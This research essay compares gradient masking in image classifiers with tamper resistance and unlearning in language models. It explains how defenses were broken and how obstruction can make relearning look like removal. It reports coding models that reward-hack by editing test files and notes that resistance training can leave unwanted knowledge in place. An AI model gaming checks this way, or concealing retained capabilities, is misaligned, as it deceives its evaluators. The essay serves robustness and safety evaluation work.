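# Gradient masking in adversarial robustness as a precedent for fine-tuning resistance without removal

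## What gradient masking is, and why slow relearning is taken as a sign of removal

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model's gradients give no useful guidance to someone searching for inputs that fool it, even though such inputs exist. Researchers coined the term in 2016 for image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "airplane" or "cat". Between 2015 and 2020, many defenses for these classifiers scored well in their developers' own tests only because of gradient masking, and they failed once other researchers designed attacks against them.

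Developers sometimes train a language model to drop a behavior, then check the result by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, back toward that behavior. Some models resist. This fine-tuning resistance, which many papers call tamper resistance, helps developers keep strangers from undoing a safeguard. Some readers also take it as evidence that the behavior is gone, but the history of gradient masking in adversarial robustness is a reason for caution. Fine-tuning may fail to bring a behavior back because nothing is left of it, or because the gradients guide the fine-tuning poorly.

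### Gradients with respect to weights and to inputs

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed the same. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

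Suppose a model has a single weight *w* that starts at 0, and a loss of (*w* − 3)². The slope of the loss at 0 is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight to 0.6, and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. With a learning rate of 1.1, the same step overshoots to 6.6 and the loss rises to 12.96, while at 0.001 the weight moves only to 0.006. The number of steps training takes therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on how much the model has to learn.

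An attack on an image classifier uses the same method, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes an attacker who finds the direction of change that makes "cat" more probable for a picture of an airplane, then changes the picture slightly in that direction. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed within a small stated limit so that the model misclassifies it. A common limit lets each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most 0.031, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person.

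The fast gradient sign method, which needs the least computation of these attacks, takes one step of the full permitted size. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the picture back inside the limit whenever it goes outside. The many-step attack is usually much stronger, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither is guaranteed to find the worst picture within the limit. Both attacks search by following the local slope. Fine-tuning also does this, but it searches among settings of the weights instead of among pictures. Such a search can fail simply because the slope is useless where it starts.

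### Whether an attack exists and whether a search finds it

Goodfellow and Papernot describe a thought experiment in which a classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture is switched to output only the most likely label. A tiny change to the picture now changes nothing in the output, so the gradient is zero and an attacker who relies on it is stuck. But the classifier still gives every picture the same label as before. The attacker can get around the obstacle by training a substitute model that imitates the defended model's labels but has smooth outputs. Adversarial examples for the substitute very often fool the original too.

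A model is robust if no picture within the limit fools it. A failed attack shows only that one search did not find a picture that fools the model. In gradient masking, such a picture exists, but the search lacks useful gradients and misses it. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish defenses that make a model more accurate under attack from those that only make the attack harder, and they call it nontrivial to tell which of the two a given defense has done.

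OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reports that the two leading defenses of the time both produced gradient masking by accident. It suggests that learning algorithms find masking fairly easily when their training rewards defense without specifying how to achieve it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that results from a defense's design, such as a processing step with no usable derivative.

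A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. One with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. The attack budget is the number of steps and the amount of data and computing that an attacker or tester may use. Athalye and colleagues object to setting it artificially low, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

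They also ask anyone who proposes a defense to try an adaptive attack, one that the attacker builds after the defense is fixed, knowing how it works. Even a serious attempt leaves the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender has to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed, and a single working attack refutes that claim.

These terms carry over to fine-tuning with some changes. An attacker who fine-tunes a model's weights directly has white-box access and can also change the weights, so the budget consists of training steps, examples and the choice of learning rate. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one, since the attacker picks the budget after the model is released.

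### Removal, suppression and obstruction

A coding model trained by reinforcement learning may be rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests. If it can also write to the test files, it may learn to edit the tests instead of fixing the program. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies coding models that had such write access during training, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) counts how often a model edits the test file rather than the solution file. In one comparison, after both models received the same additional training, a reward-hacking model did this 13% of the time and its unmodified counterpart never did.

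Now suppose the developers train the coding model to stop editing tests, and it leaves them alone on every task they try. This could be removal, where the model no longer contains what produced the editing and would have to learn it as a model that never had it would. It could be suppression, where what produced the editing is still in the weights but the behavior no longer appears in use, perhaps because a later stage of the network overrides it. Or it could be obstruction, where the basis of the behavior remains but something about the weights makes training toward the behavior slow or unstable.

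Watching the model work does not settle which of these is true. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested this on two small language models by teaching them the birth cities of invented people. Some copies were never taught a chosen subset of these facts. In other copies, Kaleem trained only the upper layers to stop giving the answers, so the lower layers certainly still encoded them. Kaleem compared the two kinds of copy using a score that equals 0.5 when a test cannot tell two models apart and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Asking both kinds about the people, in the original wording or in paraphrase, gave scores between 0.51 and 0.58. A habit such as editing tests is messier than a birth city, but there is no obvious reason why suppressing it should be easier to see from outside.

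### The relearning test

A relearning test fine-tunes a model toward the behavior it was trained to drop and measures how fast the behavior returns. The return alone proves little, because a capable model can learn to edit tests from nothing with enough training. The test therefore needs a control, a comparable model that never acquired the behavior and gets the same fine-tuning. If the treated coding model is back to editing tests after 20 steps and the control needs 400, the treated model had a head start, most likely from something that the training to stop left behind.

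*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of recovery time as a gauge of erasure to work from 2020. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) gave a clear demonstration with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a control. It tested unlearning methods, which are meant to undo the influence of chosen training examples. After unlearning, accuracy on the chosen images was around 50%. Fine-tuning on the remaining images alone brought it back to nearly 100% for many of the methods, while the retrained control stayed at 50%. This contrast held for atypical images, but on typical ones, which a classifier gets right from its other examples anyway, the unlearned models behaved much like the control.

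Relearning also detects traces that other tests miss. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half, which separated the deliberately suppressed models from the never-taught one with scores of 0.65 to 0.80. In the larger of the two models, linear probes (simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the network's internal activity) found no more trace of the cities after either of two standard unlearning methods than in the never-taught model. Yet the unlearned models learned the cities faster than the never-taught model did, by a modest margin for one method (0.58 to 0.61) and a clear one for the other (0.82).

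Fast relearning is sound evidence that a model retained knowledge, as long as the comparison includes a model that never had it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret edited out of a model came back after one to three training steps, compared with two for the unedited model, and concludes that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed". The conclusion is probably right, since a probe could still read the secret perfectly. But the paper gives no step count for a model that never knew the secret, and any model can learn some things quickly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) construct a model that reaches its target in a single step even though its internal representation carries no information about that target.

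*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) deals with the problem differently, by fine-tuning only on related text that leaves out the answers. It counts any recovered accuracy as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

If a behavior returns slowly, it is natural to infer that it was removed, and some evidence supports this. Kodama and colleagues found that more thorough erasure went with slower return in two-layer networks that recognize logical formulas and are simple enough that a person can tell from the weights what they have learned. Running training in reverse on one part of a formula barely changed the weights for that part, and the network relearned it after a median of 7 passes through the relearning data. They also trained a new network on the old one's answers for the other parts only. Its weights looked quite different from the old network's, and it took a median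 of 17 passes to learn the missing part.

Obstruction also slows relearning, as the one-weight model from earlier shows. Suppose *w* is replaced by *u*/10, and training now adjusts *u*. Starting from *u* = 0, the model computes exactly what it did before and is exactly as far from its target. But the slope with respect to *u* is only −0.6, so a step at the old learning rate takes *u* to 0.06 and *w* to 0.006, a hundredth of the earlier progress, even though nothing has been removed. Someone who guesses what has happened can restore the original pace by raising the learning rate a hundredfold.

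Rosati and colleagues did much the same to two real language models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered to leave out hazardous biology. They scaled down one group of weights in the attention layers, which govern how the model relates words to one another, and scaled up a partner group by the same factor, so the model's outputs did not change. Before the rescaling, the unfiltered model needed a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the hazardous material, and the filtered model needed 150. After it, the unfiltered model needed 225, so judged by step counts it now seemed to retain less of the hazardous material than the filtered model. The experiment used only three runs per condition. The rescaling takes a single pass over the weights, and an attacker can reverse it just as easily.

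A never-trained control is also useful here if testers check for both faster and slower relearning. If the behavior was removed, it should return at about the control's pace. If a model relearns much more slowly than the control, something from its earlier training is obstructing it, which counts against plain removal. *UNO* (2025) found differences in both directions when it compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones. Every unlearned model recovered more than the control on photographs of faces and less on handwritten digits. Siddiqui and colleagues require only that accuracy under an ideal method rise no higher than in the retrained model. That standard suits someone who wants tamper resistance, but a method that only obstructs relearning can also meet it.

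For large language models, the control is often missing because retraining a model without the unwanted material is too expensive. Testers then compare the treated model with an untreated one. This comparison can show that the treatment slowed relearning, but not whether it removed the material or obstructed relearning without removing it.

Obstruction thus poses the same problem for claims of removal that gradient masking posed for claims of robustness, because in both cases a gradient-based search fails and the failure may come from the search itself. The image-classifier cases are largely settled. For most of them, the original claim, the mechanism and the attack that broke the defense are all on record, so they show how often a failed search was mistaken for evidence that no attack existed, and how well adaptive attacks by a defense's own developers guarded against that mistake. The language-model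 cases are newer and directly concern model weights. They show what happens to fine-tuning resistance when testers train for longer or change the learning rate. A few involve models that never learned the material in question, which gives some idea of what relearning looks like when there is nothing to recover.

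## Two early cases: defensive distillation and single-step adversarial training

By 2016, the two defenses that had best resisted adversarial examples were defensive distillation and adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Much of the success of distillation and of single-step adversarial training, the form that needs the least compute, turned out to come from gradient masking. In distillation, rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic erased gradients that an attacker could have used. Models trained with the single-step method learned to have misleading gradients because that was an easy way to lower the training loss.

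### Training at one temperature and testing at another

A classifier computes one score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax can include a temperature *T*, which divides every logit first:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of class *i*, and the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary classifiers use *T* = 1. Raising *T* brings the probabilities closer together, and lowering it pushes them toward 0 or 1.

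Engineers first used distillation to compress networks, by training a small network on the probabilities that a large one produces. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used it as a defense in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a first network at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for every training picture. A badly written 7, for instance, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". They trained a second network of the same size and design on those probabilities, at the same high temperature. To classify new pictures, they set the second network's temperature back to 1.

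Papernot et al. designed defensive distillation to shrink the gradients that attackers follow. They showed that, for fixed logits, raising the softmax temperature reduces the slope of every output with respect to every pixel. They expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

In its first tests, defensive distillation sharply reduced the success rate of an attack that changed a small number of pixels by a large amount. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack could change up to 112 of a picture's 784 pixels. It tried to turn each of 100 digits into each of the nine wrong digits, and succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network. Distillation at temperature 5 cut that to 24.67%, and at temperature 100 to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes,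 the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points in the worst case.

Papernot and colleagues also found that the average gradient of the network distilled at temperature 100 was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the distilled network had become smoother around its data, and they wrote that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the defense could adapt to it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

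### Why the gradients were zero

The cause is easiest to see with two classes, such as cat and airplane. At a given temperature *T*, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap *g* between the two logits, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)). An ordinary network at temperature 1 might have a gap of 10 on some picture, which gives the other class a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. At temperature 100, softmax divides the logits by 100, so a network trained at that temperature learns a gap of about 1,000 to produce the same probability. When the temperature returns to 1 after training, softmax no longer divides the logits, and the other class's probability drops to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴.

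An attacker needs the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the probability changes with the gap multiplied by how fast the gap changes with the pixel. At temperature 1, the first factor is *p*(1 − *p*). For a gap of 10 this is about 0.000045, which is small but usable. For a gap of 1,000 it is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. Papernot and colleagues used standard 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds the first factor to zero, and the product is zero however strongly the pixel affects the gap. 64-bit arithmetic would not help in this example, since its smallest positive number is about 10⁻³²⁴.

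An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before softmax. The gap becomes 10 again, and the slope of the probability with respect to the original gap is about 0.00000045, well within the range of 32-bit arithmetic. The larger logit is still larger after the division, so the labels and the decision boundary are the same at every temperature. A picture that fools the network at temperature 100 therefore also fools it at temperature 1, so changing the temperature gives no protection.

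The original derivation held the logits fixed while the temperature rose, but training a network to lower its loss enlarges the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

The rescaling resembles the one-weight example in which training adjusted *u* instead of *w* = *u*/10. In both cases a constant factor makes a gradient-based search fail, and anyone who works out the factor can undo it.

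### The break, and where the term came from

Carlini and Wagner first examined why the original attack failed. One version used the gradients of the probabilities, which were rounded to zero. Another avoided the rounding by using the gradients of the logits, but it weighted all logits equally. If a very unlikely class's logit rises from −100 to −90, the output hardly changes, yet the attack gave this change the same weight as a drop from 10 to 0 in the leading logit. Making all the logits about 100 times larger worsened this distortion.

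Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature before taking the gradients of the probabilities, and made two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, the attack now produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

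Within weeks, a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three new attacks, each of which minimizes a different measure of how much the picture changes. On distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, all three attacks produced the chosen wrong label for 100% of pictures. The attacks had no limit on the size of the change, so the sizes matter more than the success rate. With randomly chosen wrong labels on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.18 for distilled networks and 0.16 for ordinary ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.023 for distilled networks and 0.013 for ordinary ones. Distillation may have made the attack somewhat harder, but the average on CIFAR-10 was still below the common limit of 0.031.

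Carlini and Wagner also repeated the original temperature experiment. As Papernot and colleagues had found, the old attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose. But with one of the new attacks, the temperature had almost no relation to the distance between the original picture and the nearest adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature had therefore made the old attack less effective while doing little to make the network more robust.

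Attackers can also avoid using the defended network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), another paper led by Papernot, trained a substitute network on labels obtained by querying a distilled one. The fast gradient sign method failed when the researchers applied it directly to the distilled network, but when they computed the same attack on the substitute, it fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried. The paper introduced the name "gradient masking". Its simplest example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture and so has no gradient to follow. A later survey, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), adopted the term and concluded that the substitute attack would probably work on any defense that masks gradients.

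Rounding does not fully explain why attacks fail against defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature before running the fast gradient sign method, but the attack still failed, and they could not say why. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that Papernot and colleagues later revised defensive distillation to address its numerical instabilities, but it still counts distillation as an example of gradient masking.

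Carlini and Wagner advised finding out why an attack fails against a new defense, because the reason may be superficial. The same advice applies when fine-tuning fails to bring back a behavior.

### A training goal that a failed attack can satisfy

Adversarial training is a more direct approach, and its goal is sound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

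min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, *δ* for a change within the permitted limit and *L* for the loss. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that attack. If the inner search finds the worst change and the loss is still low, no permitted change can make the model misclassify that picture.

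No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with an attack. An attack with many steps makes training many times slower, so in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a single-step attack to train on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The step moved each picture toward the class that the model considered least likely. They altered half the pictures in every training batch in this way.

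Single-step adversarial training raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, with changes of up to 16 on the 0-to-255 color scale. That was close to the 77.6% that the trained model reached on unaltered pictures. When Kurakin and colleagues let the same kind of attack take many small steps, the trained model got 1.5% right and an ordinary model 0.7%. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but found no benefit and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

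They also noticed an oddity they named label leaking. A model trained with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the correct label to compute its step, became more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They attribute this to the step altering pictures so predictably that the model can recover the correct label from the alteration. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the label and with multi-step attacks.

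In label leaking, the model recognizes traces of the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a more serious problem, in which the model makes the attack itself fail. They point out that a flexible enough model can reach a very low loss under single-step training in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted change does harm, or it can bend its loss sharply around each training image, so that the slope there is a poor guide to the loss farther away. In the second case, the single step goes in a poor direction and produces a harmless image.

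In a simplified example, darkening one pixel of an image is harmless, but making it much brighter fools the model. Normally, the slope of the loss at the original brightness points toward "brighter", so one full step finds the adversarial example. If training adds a tiny ripple to the loss that reverses the slope at that point, the step darkens the pixel instead and the attack fails during training. The much brighter pixel still fools the model, and an attacker can find it by first brightening the pixel slightly to get past the ripple, then following the slope from there.

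### White-box and transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on two models trained with single-step attacks, the Inception v3 model from Kurakin and colleagues and an Inception ResNet v2. They attacked each model with pictures computed on the model itself (a white-box attack) and with pictures transferred from other models. They then tried two simple variations on the single-step attack. One moves the picture in a random direction, using half the permitted change, before taking the gradient step. The other takes two gradient steps. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each model got wrong, for changes of up to 16/256 of the color range.

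| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Single-step-trained Inception v3 | Single-step-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Single step, computed on the model itself | 69.6 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Single step, transferred from an ordinary Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| Random move, then a single step | 80.0 | 64.8 | 37.5 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 | 41.6 |

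An attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as one who uses another model's gradients. This is true of the ordinary model, where the white-box single-step attack causes 69.6% errors and the transferred one 43.8%. For both adversarially trained models, the transferred attack causes more errors than the white-box one. The transferred images show that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit and that the white-box attack misses many of them. The training had some benefit, since the trained models make fewer errors than the ordinary one under every attack in the table. But an error rate of 26.6% badly understated how vulnerable the trained Inception v3 was, since adding a random first step to the attack raised it to 64.8%.

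For that model, the random move followed by one gradient step also beat two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the model's gradients near the picture are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. The second trained model does not show this, because two gradient steps worked better on it.

Other measurements support the idea that the attack was failing. The single-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained one. Pictures made by attacking the trained model were also less effective against other, undefended models. They caused 31.1% errors on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for pictures made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the trained model had only learned to withstand strong attacks, those attacks should still have worked on other models. Yet the trained model's gradients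 were larger than the ordinary model's, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10. A check for vanishing gradients, which would have exposed distillation at once, would therefore have found nothing wrong here.

The Papernot group had found a similar gap on MNIST. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that one adversarially trained network misclassified 10.12% of pictures under a direct single-step attack and 38.54% under one transferred from a substitute model. When the researchers trained with changes twice as large, both rates fell to around 1%. They took this as a sign that training against larger changes blocks the transferred attack, but they tested only single-step attacks.

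### Why no one had to intend it

Training produced the ripples around the training pictures without anyone designing them. It changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and the weights determine both which altered picture the attack produces and how the model classifies it. Training can therefore lower the loss by weakening the attack as well as by improving the classification. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the same comparison and warns that a defense can rely on gradient masking even when its designers try their best to avoid it.

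Masking also tends to appear partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the losses that single-step and multi-step attacks achieved during training. The losses were similar at first, so the single-step attack was a reasonable substitute for the multi-step one. Later, the multi-step attack found much higher losses. A developer who compared the attacks only at the start would have seen no sign of masking.

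Tramèr and colleagues responded by generating some of the training attacks on other, fixed models, so that the model in training could not weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients. On one version of Inception v3, this raised the loss from the single-step attack back to 18% of the loss from the multi-step attack, close to the ordinary model's 19%. The error rate under the worst of a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the error rate under the white-box single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, partly because the model had trained on fewer examples of that attack. A developer who looked only at the white-box single-step score would have rejected the model that was more robust to transferred attacks. Neither model withstood white-box multi-step attacks.

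### Multi-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Mądry and colleagues kept the training goal but used projected gradient descent for the inner search, starting from a random point within the perturbation limit. The training loss is still lower when the attack fails, but misleading gradients at the original image are no longer enough to make it fail, because the search starts elsewhere and computes a new gradient at every step.

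White-box attacks did more damage to the resulting networks than transferred attacks did, which was not the case for the single-step networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack, and 64.2% under a 7-step attack transferred from an independently trained copy. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack and 95.7% under its transferred counterpart. Networks trained on single-step attacks with large changes showed no robustness to the multi-step attack.

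Mądry and colleagues also tested the inner search by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that the search was not missing easily found points with higher loss, although they acknowledge that it cannot rule out isolated ones. An accuracy of 45.8% is far from secure, but it reflected what attackers could do much better than the single-step results had. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) still described multi-step training as robust in tests.

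Wong and colleagues also showed that a small change can decide whether single-step training works. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with steps that started from the original picture had 85.18% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under a 50-step attack. Starting the step from a random point within the limit raised accuracy under attack to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. With a step twice as long as the limit, accuracy under attack fell back to 0.00%, although accuracy on unaltered pictures was 86.05%. A random start does not guarantee success. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier trained an MNIST network with their own random-start attack, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against a 20-step attack.

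Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) traced it during a CIFAR-10 run. Around the 13th pass through the training data, accuracy under the single-step attack suddenly rose while accuracy under a 10-step attack collapsed. The network had overfitted to the single-step attack, and its accuracy under that attack rose on test pictures as well as training pictures. Holding back pictures for testing, the usual check for overfitting, would therefore not have caught the problem.

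Researchers are still working on this problem. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to multi-step attacks falling to 0% within a few passes, and groups the many proposed remedies into families such as added randomness and adaptive step sizes. Researchers have not settled on the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) relates the problem to backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's output, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights.

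### Masking by accident and masking that training rewards

Defensive distillation did not use attacks in training, so training did not reward the model for making them fail. The zero gradients came from testing at a different temperature and from the limits of 32-bit numbers. Very confident models can have the same problem even when the temperature stays the same. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in paper-ballot classifiers whose outputs had reached complete certainty, traced them to floating-point limits, and overcame them by changing the attack's loss. Such masking is fairly easy to find because the gradients are exactly zero, and changing the scale or loss often restores them.

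In single-step adversarial training, the model can lower its training loss by making the attack fail. The resulting gradients are nonzero and correctly computed, but they point in poor directions for an attack. An attacker therefore has to search differently, using a random start, more steps or another model's gradients. Training against the new search may not solve the problem, because the model can learn to make that search fail too, as happened with the MNIST network that had 18.0% accuracy.

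Both kinds of masking have a plausible counterpart in fine-tuning. Slow relearning that comes only from the scale of the weights resembles accidental masking. Learned masking is a greater concern when developers train a model against simulated fine-tuning, as in TAR, a defense for language models whose weights are public. The simulated attacker takes a limited number of steps with particular settings, and training can succeed by making those steps ineffective while leaving the unwanted knowledge in place. To detect this, a tester needs fine-tuning runs that differ from the simulated ones, just as Kurakin and colleagues needed a multi-step attack to see that their single-step result did not hold.

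## Nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, seven of which relied on obfuscated gradients

By early 2018, developers routinely tested new defenses against many-step attacks, and some defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues investigated how many of these results came from gradient masking. They took the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference on neural networks, and kept all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two defenses with proofs and the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine papers proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its developers did not intend as a defense.

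Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the kind of masking that follows from a defense's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had set. That restriction matters because anyone can break a defense by making larger changes than it was meant to withstand. The selection rule makes seven out of nine a meaningful rate, although the sample is small and comes from a single year.

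The table gives each defense's accuracy under the new attacks. Where developers had combined a defense with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone.

| Defense | What it does | Pictures | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into a row of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures with unusual distances to their neighbors inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
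| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar, more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest one an image generator can make | MNIST | 55% |
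| Multi-step adversarial training | Trains on pictures from a many-step attack | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attack pictures made on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows use different data sets and permitted changes, so they are not a ranking. Cascade adversarial training, for example, was tested against changes of at most 0.015 per color value, about half the 0.031 used for the other CIFAR-10 defenses.

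### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients and how to attack them

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense includes a step with no usable derivative. For example, a defense might round every color value to the nearest tenth before the network classifies the picture. A pixel at 0.54 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to the pixel still gives 0.5. The derivative of the rounding step is zero there, even if the network behind it is very sensitive to that pixel.

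Athalye and colleagues attack such defenses with a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a model. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the slopes of all the stages until it reaches the pixels. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome stage with a smooth stand-in. If the stage returns something close to the original picture, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing and so has a slope of 1. For a defense that first applies a step *g* and then a classifier *f*, this amounts to

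∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇ₓ *f*(*x*), evaluated at *g*(*x*)

In the rounding example, suppose the network's loss has a slope of 2 at 0.5. The true slope through the defense is 0 × 2 = 0, but the attacker uses 1 × 2 = 2 and makes the pixel brighter. Once the pixel passes 0.55, the defense rounds it to 0.6. This changes the network's input by 0.1, although the attacker has changed the picture by little more than 0.01.

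The substitute function's gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The attack also depends on keeping the real defense in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack did not work at all on PixelDefend and was many times weaker on thermometer encoding.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify a picture. A gradient computed once is correct for that set of choices, but the defense will make different ones next time. An attacker can overcome this with expectation over transformation, which means computing the gradient for several random draws and following the average. For stochastic activation pruning, ten draws per step were enough. The defense's original evaluation had used only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues also had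 to fix a numerical problem, because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. With these changes, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

Vanishing and exploding gradients affect defenses that run a long computation before classifying, such as a search for a cleaner version of the picture. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the stages, so the gradient can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. With 100 stages, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ if each slope is 0.5 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each is 1.5.

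Here the attacker can change variables, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterization. The attacker adjusts a set of numbers *z* instead of the pixels, and turns *z* into a picture with a function *h*. The attacker chooses *h* so that the long computation *g* leaves these pictures unchanged, that is, *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*). The gradient then has to pass only through *h* and the classifier, not *g*.

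### Thermometer encoding

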